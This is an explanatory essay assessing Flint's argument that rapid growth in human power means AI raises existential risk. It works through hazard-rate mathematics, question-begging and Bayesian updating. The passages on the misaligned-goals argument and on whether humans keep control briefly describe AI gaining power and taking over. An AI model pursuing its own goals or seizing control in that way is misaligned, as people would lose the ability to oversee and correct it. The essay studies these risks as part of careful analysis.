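# Does rapid past technological progress show that powerful AI will raise existential risk?

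## The argument from growing human power

The argument from growing human power uses history to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity's survival. Many other arguments for that conclusion start from a theory of what goals machines might develop. Over thousands of years people have gained increasing power over the world, and they can now plausibly destroy themselves, which their distant ancestors could not. AI seems likely to give people much more power within a short time, so it will add to the danger unless something intervenes. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, set out this reasoning in a 2021 blog post, but the worry behind it goes back at least to the first atomic bombs.

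### Existential risk and power

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord credits his colleague Nick Bostrom with widening the subject in 2002 from extinction to other irreversible disasters. Ord describes two such disasters. Civilisation might collapse everywhere and never recover, leaving perhaps a thousandth of today's population to live with very little opportunity. Or a worldwide tyranny might last long enough to develop the surveillance technology that would make it permanent. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord doesn't count even a new dark age as an existential catastrophe if humanity could eventually recover from it.

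Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe within a given period. Ord puts it at about 1 in 100 for the twentieth century and about 1 in 6 for the twenty-first. He presents both figures as best guesses, open to revision, because nobody can observe many human civilisations and count how many fail.

In this argument, power is the ability to change the future of life on Earth, for good or ill. Flint (2021) proposes a rough test in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*. A system is powerful if a small change to its design would have a much larger effect on the future of life. Finance, justice, government and international cooperation are powerful by this test. The Curiosity rover on Mars is not, because it affects the future only through the people who study its data. Flint adds that the people who work inside a powerful system generally cannot redirect it or shut it down,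 and that its actions need not serve their interests. So a gain in "human power" is a gain for the species as a whole, or for whoever controls the system, and most individuals may gain nothing.

Powerful AI means AI that can do, with little or no human help, most of the work through which people now shape the future.

### Power without wisdom

Later writers still borrow the astronomer Carl Sagan's formulation of the underlying worry. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) wrote that many of our dangers come from science and technology, but that the deeper cause is that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise." He thought the present was the first time any species had become a danger to itself through its own voluntary actions, and he supported the claim with a list of dates. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s,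 but nobody discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. Physicists built nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists did not understand what a thermonuclear war would do to the whole planet until 1983. In both cases, people had the technology decades before they understood its dangers. Sagan made a small argument from this track record when he asked his readers to look at the dates, then at the technologies under development, and to consider whether other dangers, some perhaps more serious, were still undiscovered.

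Sagan did not want to give up technology, because sooner or later an asteroid or comet will hit the Earth, and a society that had gone back to hunting and gathering could do nothing about it. The threats and the remedies, he wrote, "both issue from the same font." He also included the means of deflecting asteroids in his list of dangers.

Ord traces the same idea through history. He identifies three transitions that sped up the growth of human power: farming, about 10,000 years ago; the scientific method, about 400 years ago; and the Industrial Revolution. In his account, a fourth came in 1945 with the first atomic bomb, when humans became powerful enough that they might be able to destroy themselves, and the threat from humanity itself exceeded the threats from nature. Within a few years, a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than every explosive used in the Second World War. Ord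 writes that humanity's wisdom, meanwhile, has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and he expects the risk to rise with each century if power keeps growing faster than wisdom. He is not arguing against technology either, because without it, he writes, the accumulated risk of natural disasters would eventually doom us.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since applied the idea to his own field in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The essay takes its title from a line in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle it.

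Sagan, Ord and Amodei all argue that the danger comes from power growing faster than wisdom. On their view, growing power need not be dangerous if wisdom keeps pace, so applying the claim to a new technology requires judging both, and wisdom is very hard to measure. Flint's argument has no premise about wisdom and connects risk directly to power, which makes it simpler but also cruder. It allows for wisdom only through the qualifier "by default".

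### Flint's minimal case

The "epistemic minimalist" of Flint's title is someone who wants to assume as little as possible. Flint asks how little we need to believe to justify paying attention to AI, and tries to argue for concern about AI without several assumptions that other writers had relied on. The argument does not require AI systems to be agents, have goals, or reason about the consequences of their actions. It also does not depend on whether the world ends up with one powerful system or many, whether one group or several control them, or how fast "takeoff" is, meaning the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

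This restraint comes partly from the history of the field. Early writers on AI safety relied heavily on fast takeoff and on an AI that repeatedly improves itself. Later writers stopped relying on these ideas because they came to think the situation was worrying at any speed, though they had not concluded that the older arguments were wrong. Flint expected the debate about goals and agency to go the same way. Understanding these concepts might be central to solving the problem, but one could state the problem without them.

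The other reason is that it is hard to be confident in an argument that depends on one scenario. By 2021 researchers were discussing a fast-growing number of scenarios. Richard Ngo had described AI systems as intelligent agents that people would have to deal with. Andrew Critch had described the gradual automation of factories, bureaucracies and financial systems, with no single machine in charge. Robin Hanson had described a world run by emulations, software copies of human minds. Each scenario has its own premises, and the doubts about them compound. Someone who gives five independent premises a probability of 80% each should give only about 33% to all five together. Flint wanted the part of the argument that holds in every scenario. That part still has several premises, so it has an advantage only if they are hard to deny.

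Flint's post argues in four stages that AI deserves attention, that it deserves concern, that humanity is not already dealing with it adequately, and that people can probably do something about it. AI deserves attention because powerful systems may be able to run without human parts. Flint says this is not yet a reason to worry. If astronomers found an object in the solar system whose shape and motion were unlike those of any planet, moon or comet, they would study it closely, but its strangeness alone would not make it a threat.

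The argument moves from attention to concern because humans seek power. When they could build a new kind of powerful system, they have usually used it to pursue their own goals, although Flint notes that they have coordinated to hold some kinds back. Humans are also good at gradually improving anything they can tinker with, from aeroplanes to plumbing. They have never been able to tinker with the human mind in this way, and every powerful system so far has included human minds, so no such system has been open to improvement in all its parts. AI systems would be fully open to improvement, so Flint expects them and the people who use them to grow more powerful over years or decades, the pace at which people usually improve things.

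### The premises

Flint wrote the case for concern in ordinary paragraphs. As numbered steps, it comes to this:

1. Human power has grown over the past few millennia.
2. Existential risk is far higher now than it was then, even if we leave out any risk from AI.
3. The growth in human power caused the rise in existential risk.
4. So quick gains in human power raise existential risk by default.
5. AI will bring a quick gain in human power.

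Conclusion: AI will raise existential risk by default.

The first premise is the easiest to support. According to Ord, farming cut the land needed to support one person by a factor of a hundred, and 2,000 years ago Han China united about sixty million people, roughly a hundred thousand times as many as any foraging community ever had. Industry and nuclear physics later increased human power further.

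Flint excludes AI from the second premise "in order to make sure the argument is non-circular". If the evidence that risk has risen were mostly evidence about AI, a defender would be assuming the conclusion. The exclusion also means that Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century, which includes the danger from AI, cannot support the premise without adjustment. His estimate of 1 in 100 for the last century fits better, since in the talk he ties that figure to the nuclear age.

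Premise 3 is the counterfactual claim that, in Flint's words, existential risk "would not exist if humans had not gained power", or would at least be vastly reduced. The weaker version is better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened people long before they had much power. The premise also has to be about the net effect of growing power. As Sagan and Ord both point out, some of that growth has made people safer from natural disasters, so the premise is true only if the new dangers outweigh this protection.

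The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which draws a general rule from the history of one species on one planet, as described in the first three premises. Flint pictures a graph of existential risk against human power over ten thousand years and describes its trend as "very much up-and-to-the-right," but the post gives no data for it. The graph's axes are also power and risk, whereas premise 4 is about *quick* gains in power. The step from 3 to 4 is therefore an induction, so premise 4 could be false even if the first three premises are true. The conclusion follows deductively from premises 4 and 5.

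Premise 5 is a forecast. Flint claims only that AI is more likely than anything else going on in the world to give humans a rapid increase in power. Later writers have been more specific about how large the increase could be. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks on a task, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 he thought such AI could be one or two years away and had a very strong chance of arriving within a few. Premise 5 doesn't require AI this capable, because AI that fell well short of it could still increase human power quickly.

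### What "by default" concedes

The conclusion allows for exceptions. Flint grants that some ways of quickly increasing human power, including skilful AI development, do not increase existential risk, and that a rapid gain in power has reduced it at certain times and places. A single counterexample, such as a technology that made humanity safer, therefore does not refute premise 4. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the general trend is flat or falling, or that AI is one of the exceptions.

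Flint uses the phrase in two senses. In the first, someone who knows only that a development will give people much more power should expect existential risk to rise, though more detailed knowledge can override that expectation. In the second, existential risk will rise if people carry on as usual. In the third stage of the post, Flint describes what carrying on as usual looks like. The world seemed in 2021 to be rolling out machine learning exactly as fast as ordinary economic incentives would dictate, and Flint took this as evidence that humanity had made no coordinated effort to choose the wisest pace. Flint asks readers to imagine the world rolling out nuclear weapons on the same basis. The market rate might happen to be the wisest one, but there is no particular reason to think so. If the world had chosen its pace with care, it would no longer be carrying on as usual, and the conclusion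 would not apply to it in the same way. Choosing with care takes the wisdom that Sagan and Ord write about, and Flint likewise compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly acquires enormous power.

The argument also doesn't establish how large the increase would be. A rise from one in a million to two in a million would make the conclusion true but worry hardly anyone. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out this limit when he reviewed the post in *Alignment Newsletter* in August 2021. He judged that there was room to quibble with some of the steps but that "this sort of argument basically works". He added that it establishes only that AI risk is worth looking into, and that justifying any particular line of work, especially on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), would take much more specific arguments.

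### Whether humans keep control

Flint leaves open whether humans will eventually lose control to machines, as they do in many accounts of AI risk, because people first gain power in each of the usual scenarios. They might hold it for a few minutes before a self-improving AI takes over, hold it for decades before losing it to a tangle of AI services that nobody understands, or never lose it. In every case, human power rises quickly for a period, and premise 4 applies to that period. Later events may add to the danger, or reduce it if the machines turn out to be benign, but they cannot undo the danger people have already faced.

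The reasoning is sound, but it is much more informative about scenarios in which human control of AI lasts. People who hold a new power for decades have time to misuse it, fight over it or have accidents with it. If they hold it for only minutes, they have almost no time for any of this, and nearly all of the danger lies in what the AI does next, about which the five premises imply nothing.

### How it differs from other arguments

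The best-known alternative is the argument from misaligned goals. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, breaks it into steps: people will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously; they will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare; the systems will become competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals; and so AI will control the future, in ways at odds with what is good for people. Each step is open to dispute, and the most common doubt is whether AI would tend to have harmful goals at all. Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, thinks the strong version of this argument rests on an unstated assumption that AI systems pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, which is not what his company's researchers have found. Flint's argument does not depend on any of these steps,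 because even obedient AI gives power to the people it obeys. But its claim is only that people are about to become more powerful and that this has tended to be dangerous. It identifies no mechanism, so it gives less guidance about what to work on than the argument from misaligned goals, which identifies AI's goals as the problem.

Other arguments are closer to Flint's, and some of the standard objections to them also apply to it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) argues that AI is especially worth trying to influence because it will change the world more than other developments will. That view is neutral about whether the change will be good or bad, whereas Flint uses history to argue that it will be bad by default. Ben Garfinkel has pointed out that large effects alone don't make AI worth trying to influence, since people must also have a feasible way of steering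 those effects, which may not have been true of the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts also notes, in its longer list, that the continued production of electricity has an enormous impact on the world, yet nobody treats electricity companies as an existential risk for that reason. Flint can answer that electricity is not bringing a *new* and rapid gain in human power. A related argument holds that people who agree well enough today might, with much more power, choose futures that the rest of humanity would regard as catastrophic. AI Impacts objects that this applies to anything that empowers people, not just AI. To answer that objection, Flint has to rely on premise 5 and on the claim that AI will bring more power, sooner, than any other foreseeable development.

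Commenters on Flint's post argued that the appeal to history is circular. If past progress was dangerous only because it led towards technologies such as AI, they said, then someone who doubts that AI is dangerous has no reason to accept that past progress raised existential risk. They also argued that a defender must show that current progress could reach a qualitatively new kind of power, one that makes possible an outcome that no earlier technology could cause.

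## What it means to say that existential risk has risen

Both objections depend on which kind of existential risk has risen. Flint's second premise is that existential risk is far higher now than it was a few thousand years ago, but Flint doesn't say over what period to measure it. "Existential risk" can mean the chance of a catastrophe next year or the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the future, and either can rise while the other falls.

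### The hazard rate and total future risk

The hazard rate is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a particular year, given survival until then. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treat it as a function of the overall state of technology, good and bad together. In their account, a widespread ability to engineer pathogens raises the hazard rate, and an ability to detect new diseases and develop vaccines lowers it.

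Total future risk is the probability, seen from a given date, that an existential catastrophe ever happens after it. To calculate it, plot the hazard rate h against time and take the area under the curve from date t onwards. Then:

H(t) = ∫ h(s) ds, from s = t to infinity

R(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t))

Here R(t) is total future risk and exp(−H(t)) is the probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe. The exponential appears because surviving a long period means surviving every short stretch of it, so the chances of surviving each stretch multiply. When the area H(t) is small, total future risk is almost equal to it, so an area of 0.01 gives a risk of 1.0%. An area of 1 gives 63%, and an area of 3 gives 95%.

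The literature uses "cumulative risk" in different senses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it for the area under the hazard curve, which can exceed 1 and so isn't a probability. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses it for the probability of at least one catastrophe over N periods, which is 1 − (1 − r)^N if each period carries a risk of r.

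Thorstad's main point is that a risk leaves a very different impression when stated per century than when stated over a long period. A risk that looks negligible in any one century makes catastrophe nearly certain if it persists for long enough. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk per century would have to stay below about two in a million.

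If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, the area under the curve is infinite and total future risk is 100% from every date. Some economic models of AI have this property. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it climbs steadily as the economy grows exponentially. In another, it levels off at a ceiling. If growth continues forever, the hazard rate rises in both versions, but total future risk cannot rise because it is already 100% at the start.

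Most published estimates fall between the two measures, because they give the risk within a fixed period. A constant hazard rate of about 0.18% a year would produce Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century. *Existential Risk*, a later paper by Bostrom, reports that estimates of 10–20% "total existential risk in this century" are fairly typical, where "total" means from all causes, not over all future time. A figure for one century is essentially an average hazard rate, so when Ord puts the risk higher for this century than for the last, he is saying the hazard rate has risen.

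### A worked example

Suppose that the hazard rate was zero until 1945, is 0.1% a year from 1945 to 2045, and is zero afterwards. The numbers are invented, but the mid-twentieth-century jump resembles the history in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that there were probably no significant existential risks before then, apart from a very rare asteroid or comet strike.

| Seen from | Hazard rate that year | Dangerous years still to come | Total future risk |
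|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 0 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 1945 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 1995 | 0.1% | 50 | 4.9% |
| 2026 | 0.1% | 19 | 1.9% |
| 2045 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1830 the whole dangerous century lies ahead, so the area under the curve is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and total future risk is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Total future risk is the same in 1945, when the dangerous century begins. By 2026 only 19 dangerous years are left, and total future risk has dropped to 1.9%.

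The hazard rate jumps in 1945, but total future risk doesn't rise then or at any other time. A hazard rate cannot be negative, so the area under the rest of the curve can only shrink or stay the same as time passes, whatever the curve's shape. If existential risk has risen over ten thousand years, the rise must be in something other than total future risk.

People who live through a jump in the hazard rate could easily mistake it for a fall in humanity's chance of long-term survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe how a sudden leap in technology can lead to this mistake by raising the hazard rate at once. In their simplest model, the leap does not reduce the chance of long-term survival.

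### The contribution of a precursor

A precursor is an earlier technology that is harmless in itself but needed for a later dangerous one. Its contribution is total future risk with that technology minus total future risk without it, both seen from the same date:

contribution = R(t) with the precursor − R(t) without it

Suppose that nobody could have built the dangerous technology of 1945 without some discovery made in 1830. Michael Faraday's work on electricity is the usual example. With the discovery, total future risk seen from 1830 is 9.5%. Without it, total future risk is zero, so the discovery contributes 9.5 percentage points, even though the hazard rate stays at zero for another 115 years. This is consistent with the finding that total future risk never rises, because the 9.5 points are the difference between two possible histories seen from 1830, not a change between two dates in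 one history.

The contributions of different discoveries can add up to more than the total risk. If the technology of 1945 depended on ten earlier discoveries, each of them contributes all 9.5 points of risk. So does metalworking, and perhaps fire. Plotting these contributions against the dates of the discoveries would produce a flat line, so even a complete list of dangerous precursors would not give Flint a rising graph.

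A discovery's contribution to risk also depends on what would have happened without it. If someone else would have made the discovery thirty years later, and the only effect had been to shift the dangerous century to 1975–2075, the contribution would be zero. If the delay had instead stretched the danger to 150 years at the same hazard rate, total future risk would have been 13.9%, and making the discovery in 1830 would have reduced it by 4.4 points. Nobody can observe the alternative history, so any claim about a precursor's contribution depends partly on assumptions about how technology would have developed without it.

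Ord's looser term for things of this kind is "existential risk factor". The EA Forum's entry *existential risk factor* defines this as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it. A precursor with a positive contribution counts as a risk factor from the day somebody invents it, however far off the danger is.

### Why a rational observer cannot expect their estimate to rise

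Total future risk cannot rise along a fixed hazard curve, but estimates of that risk can rise because nobody knows the curve. Someone who learned in 1945 that atomic bombs worked had good reason to become more pessimistic. One might hope to rescue the historical trend by treating it as a steady rise in well-informed estimates and extending it into the future.

The rules of probability don't allow this. Let p be an observer's estimate of total future risk today, and let q be the probability they give to a catastrophe before some later date. Let m be the estimate they expect to hold on that date, on average, if humanity is still there. Then:

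p = q × 1 + (1 − q) × m

m = (p − q) / (1 − q) ≤ p

The first line splits the future into two cases: the catastrophe comes before the later date, or it doesn't and the observer's later estimate applies. The second line rearranges the first, and m is never greater than p because p cannot be more than 1. In the worked example, seen from 1945 and looking ahead to 2026, p is 9.5%, q is 7.8% and m is 1.9%. If a catastrophe in the meantime is impossible, q is zero and m equals p.

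This rule is about averages, so people can still predict which way an estimate will probably move. In a 2023 essay on how beliefs about AI risk ought to change, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is therefore 8%, and you can predict with 80% confidence that it will rise to 10% in a mile. There is also a 20% chance that you will see the sign and the risk will drop to zero, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by probability, is still 8%.

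Carlsmith adds that an observer should never see more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will later become x times larger. Someone who puts the risk at 1% today should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever reasonably put it at 10%. Carlsmith once broke this rule himself. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, which implied about 92% confidence that things would go well if such AI arrived. When he imagined actually facing such systems, he expected to be much more frightened than this implied, and he concluded that 5% had been too low.

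If sensible estimates of total future risk rose in the past, it was therefore because of bad news, such as the discovery that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Nobody can rationally expect further news to be bad on average, since anyone who did would already have raised their estimate. But a person can reasonably expect the hazard rate to double by 2050, just as someone in a boat can expect rougher water downstream.

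Real people don't always follow the rule. Kevin Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that as people sort themselves into ideological groups, their beliefs often move in predictable ways, which violates what probability theorists call the martingale property. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that someone who updates correctly must on average become more certain as their beliefs move, and they turn this into a statistical test. So if experts or the public have grown steadily more worried about the end of the world, the trend might reflect a run of bad news or predictable drift.

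### Actual risk and believed risk

Actual risk is the probability of a catastrophe given all the facts of the time, known or unknown, such as how the chemistry works, how many warheads exist, and how often the warning systems fail. Believed risk is the probability that people at the time assigned to the catastrophe, and either kind of risk can exist without the other.

Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible. Bostrom still counts it as the first man-made existential risk, because he defines risk by the best estimate available at the time, and people then could not rule the disaster out. His definition is useful for making decisions, since people can only act on what they know, but it is less useful for measuring a historical trend, because it would show a spike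 in risk where there was no actual danger.

In Sagan's example of CFCs, by contrast, the danger existed for decades before anyone noticed it. According to Physics Today (1995), the independent scientist James Lovelock used a highly sensitive detector he had designed to show in 1973 that nearly all the CFCs ever made were still in the lower atmosphere. Sherwood Rowland recalled in his Nobel lecture that this finding started the work on CFCs and ozone. Rowland and Mario Molina asked what eventually became of the gases and found the answer in 1974.

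Bostrom classes the thinning of the ozone layer as a global disaster that humanity could endure, so the CFCs that industry made were probably not an existential risk. But the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued that basing the same products on bromine instead of chlorine could have caused a planetary catastrophe. If he was right, a great deal depended for decades on an industrial choice that nobody knew was important, and throughout that time people believed the risk was zero.

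Nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, lies between these cases. AIP's *Wintry Doom* (2022), a history by Spencer Weart, shows that scientists had some warning. In 1956 an unpublicised study by the US Weather Bureau called it conceivable that dust from a nuclear war could start a new ice age. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the effects would probably stay within the climate's normal variability, though it said it could not rule out something more dramatic. The panel had concentrated on dust and had not fully accounted for smoke. Although nothing about the weapons had changed, believed risk rose sharply in 1983, when a group that included Sagan published its calculations.

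Fear of nuclear winter may even have reduced the actual risk. In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) argue that the theory of nuclear winter helped to end the arms race, and they report that the world's nuclear arsenal has since shrunk more than sixfold. Some of them worked on the theory themselves, and Weart is more cautious, writing that the warnings probably influenced only some policymakers. If the theory had any such effect, the danger fell partly because people had become more afraid.

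A history of what people feared is a poor guide to the hazard rate. Before 1945 hardly anyone thought that technology could destroy humanity, but this doesn't prove that they were safe, just as the lack of concern about CFCs in 1960 didn't prove that CFCs were harmless. A growing list of known dangers doesn't prove that the danger has grown, either. When Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, people gained a new reason to fear asteroids, but asteroids had not become more common.

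### Which quantity each premise needs

Premises 1 and 5 are about human power, so they require no measure of risk. Premise 2 requires the actual hazard rate, averaged over a period such as a century. Slides that Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented in January 2025 summarise the common view that technology has historically increased existential risk, and list nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI as the main sources. Flint leaves AI out of premise 2, so only the other three can support it.

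Premise 3, that the growth of power caused the rise, requires comparing today's hazard rate with what it would be if humans had never become powerful. Comparing total future risk would give a strange result, because if natural disasters would eventually doom a humanity without technology, as Ord points out, gaining power could not have increased it. A precursor's contribution matters to premise 3 only if a defender wants to blame a technology for dangers that appeared long after it.

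Premise 4 generalises from that history, so it is also a claim about the hazard rate, namely that quick gains in power tend to raise it. With premise 5, it implies that the hazard rate will by default go up when powerful AI arrives. It doesn't follow that AI would raise total future risk, which also matters to somebody deciding whether to build it. Suppose that without AI the hazard rate would be 0.1% a year for the next hundred years and zero after that, for a total future risk of 9.5%. If AI tripled the hazard rate for twenty years and then helped people bring it down to zero, the total would be only 5.8%. If the tripled rate lasted the whole century instead, the total would be 26%. To show that AI raises total risk, Flint needs the further premise that AI will not later make the world safe enough to compensate for the danger it brings at first.

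## The objection that the argument is circular

Premises 2 and 3 are about the past, so a defender needs evidence about the past that people can accept before they have made up their minds about AI. A critic commenting on Flint's post argued that, for almost all of history, no such evidence exists.

### The exchange under the post

The discussion began with a milder complaint, that most new technologies reduce existential risk because they give people more ways to cope with something like a meteor impact. Flint accepted this benefit but wrote that danger comes from combining risky technologies with a badly coordinated humanity, and that most technologies give that humanity more power. On this view, existential risk rises when humanity develops bioweapons, but also when it develops their precursors, and so on back through earlier technologies. Flint's evidence was that rapid technological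 development has given people great power over life on Earth, which they use unreliably. Flint thought the clearest sign of this was that existential risk is high and comes mostly from humans.

The critic thought this was circular, since on Flint's account the earlier change was dangerous only because it led to bioweapons, AI and other technologies whose dangers are still in the future. The critic agreed that current progress might well be producing dangerous levels of power, but said a defender would have to argue for that directly and not from history.

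Flint replied that every existential risk is about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, since otherwise we wouldn't be here. People conclude that bioweapons are a risk even though they have never caused such a catastrophe. So to judge the risk at some past date, we have to ask how close humanity was coming to danger and how badly coordinated it was at the time.

Flint is right that the lack of past catastrophes doesn't settle the question. But people who worry about bioweapons have other evidence, such as what biologists know about pathogens, or laboratory accidents. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) recounts that in 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe, and leaked again two weeks after the laboratory got its licence back. That is worrying whatever one thinks about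 AI. The critic asked what similar evidence there was that progress in, say, the nineteenth century had been dangerous.

The critic said that technological progress posed no existential risk until 1945, or a few years earlier for the few who knew about the bomb. Before then nobody thought it threatened humanity's existence, and the critic believed they were right. To disagree, the critic said, one would have to take the "rather strange viewpoint" that Michael Faraday's work increased existential risk because it would lead, hundreds of years later, to unfriendly AI. Flint asked whether the critic meant to measure past risk by what people believed at the time. The critic said no and conceded that Faraday may have contributed to existential risk, but argued that only people who already feared AI had any reason to think so, so the example could not convince anyone else.

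### True premises that cannot persuade

The critic's last comment is that the argument begs the question, which an argument can do even when its premises are true. If AI does end in catastrophe, and nobody could have built it without electricity, then Faraday's discoveries did contribute to existential risk, as precursors. The premise and conclusion would both be true, but the argument would still give a doubter no reason to change their mind.

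Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument beg the question. Ritola (2009) compares the main accounts in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*. On the objective account, which John Biro developed, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first having grounds for the conclusion. On the subjective account of David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whether an argument begs the question depends on how the person making it came to believe the premise.

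Suppose somebody argues that Jones has never married, so he is a bachelor. If they learned the premise from the municipal registers, the argument is perfectly good. But if they decided from Jones's appearance that he must be a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and later forgot where the idea came from, the same argument is circular. Ritola also describes a loan applicant who gives a bank manager the name of a Mrs Smith as a reference. The manager doesn't know whether to trust Mrs Smith, so the applicant vouches for her. Both may be honest, and the manager could check up on either, but a manager who takes each one's word for the other has learned nothing. Ritola thinks that both accounts capture something important and that philosophers should keep both.

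Flint's original post does not beg the question on either account. On the subjective account, it would do so if Flint had come to believe that past progress was dangerous only because of a prior fear of AI. But Flint deliberately left AI out of the evidence in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*. On the objective account, the post would beg the question if nobody could know that risk had risen without first knowing that AI is dangerous, but nuclear weapons are separate evidence that it had risen. The reply about precursors is more vulnerable to the objection. A defender who uses Faraday's work to show that AI is dangerous, and the danger of AI to show that Faraday's work was dangerous, is in the same position as the bank manager.

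The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) uses an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright to show that whether an argument is circular can depend on the evidence for its premise. Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she isn't Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but the girl's looks are evidence that she is Jessica only if you already have some reason to rule out Jocelyn, so they can't supply that reason. If you instead check her passport and find Jessica's name, the same inference does give you a reason to rule out Jocelyn, because the passport is good evidence whether or not you had already ruled her out.

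Faraday's work is like the girl's face. Only someone who already has grounds for thinking that AI is dangerous can treat the fact that the work led towards AI as evidence that it was dangerous. Nuclear weapons are more like the passport. Flint would therefore beg the question by defending premise 2 with Faraday's work, but not by defending the same premise with nuclear weapons. So we can't tell from the five premises alone whether the argument is circular.

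The critic's complaint that Flint would convince only people who were already convinced is also partly about the audience. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers widely agree that whether an argument can justify its conclusion is a separate question from whether it can remove a particular audience's doubts. Someone who fears bioweapons but not AI could accept that the precursors of bioweapons were dangerous, so the history of biology might persuade them, but it would not persuade someone who doubts both dangers.

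Most of this philosophical work is about deductive inference. Flint's step from the history of technology to AI is inductive, so the evidence can support its conclusion to varying degrees, which probability theory handles better.

### A probability test

Evidence supports a hypothesis only if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule states by how much:

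odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the hypothesis is that powerful AI would be dangerous if people built it, and the evidence is that Faraday made enormous progress with electricity. Whether a twenty-first-century machine is dangerous had no effect on nineteenth-century experiments, so Faraday's success is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. His success does make it more likely that people will one day build powerful AI, but that is a different hypothesis, which bears on premise 5 rather than on the danger.

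Nuclear weapons can count as evidence because they bear on AI through a general law. Call the law "more power brings more risk", and take somebody who is undecided about it and gives it a probability of 50%. They think nuclear weapons are 90% likely to be an existential danger if the law holds and 50% likely if it doesn't. For AI they give 60% if the law holds and 20% if it doesn't. The figures for AI are lower because they are less sure that AI will make people much more powerful. All these numbers are invented. Suppose this person now becomes certain that nuclear weapons are an existential danger:

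probability of the law = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 = 64%

danger from AI, before = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%

danger from AI, after = 0.643 × 0.6 + 0.357 × 0.2 = 46%

The person only had to assume that AI would be more likely to be dangerous if the law held, not that AI is dangerous. A sceptic can reject that assumption, for instance by holding that AI differs too much from earlier technologies for any law about them to apply to it. For this sceptic, the probability that AI is dangerous doesn't change.

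The calculation also assumes that once the person knows whether the law holds, learning about nuclear weapons gives them no further evidence about AI. That may be false. If nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly because governments coordinate badly, the same weakness could make AI dangerous even if there is no general law, and 46% is too low. If decades of living with nuclear weapons have taught governments how to handle dangerous technologies, 46% is too high.

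Six percentage points is a modest gain, and the person gets all six only by becoming certain that nuclear weapons were an existential danger. They already thought this 70% likely, so the change comes only from removing the remaining doubt. If they end up 80% sure instead, the probability of the law rises to 55% and the probability of danger from AI to 42%. How sure anyone should be depends on the evidence about nuclear war itself. A second confirmed danger, with the same probabilities as the first and independent of it in the same way, would raise the probability of the law to 76% and of danger from AI to 51%. Even certainty about the law would raise the probability of danger from AI to no more than 60%.

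Harmless technologies have to count as evidence too. On the same figures, a technology that greatly increases human power without creating an existential danger is 10% likely if the law holds and 50% likely if it doesn't. Adding one such case to the nuclear one lowers the probability that the law holds from 64% to 26%, and the probability of danger from AI to 31%, which is below its starting value.

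This means the Faraday example hurts the defender's case. If we set AI aside, electricity gave people a great deal of power and, on the critic's account, created no existential danger for the next century, which is evidence against the law. The defender can reply that electricity was dangerous because it led to AI, but that reply assumes the conclusion, that AI is dangerous, in order to dismiss a counterexample.

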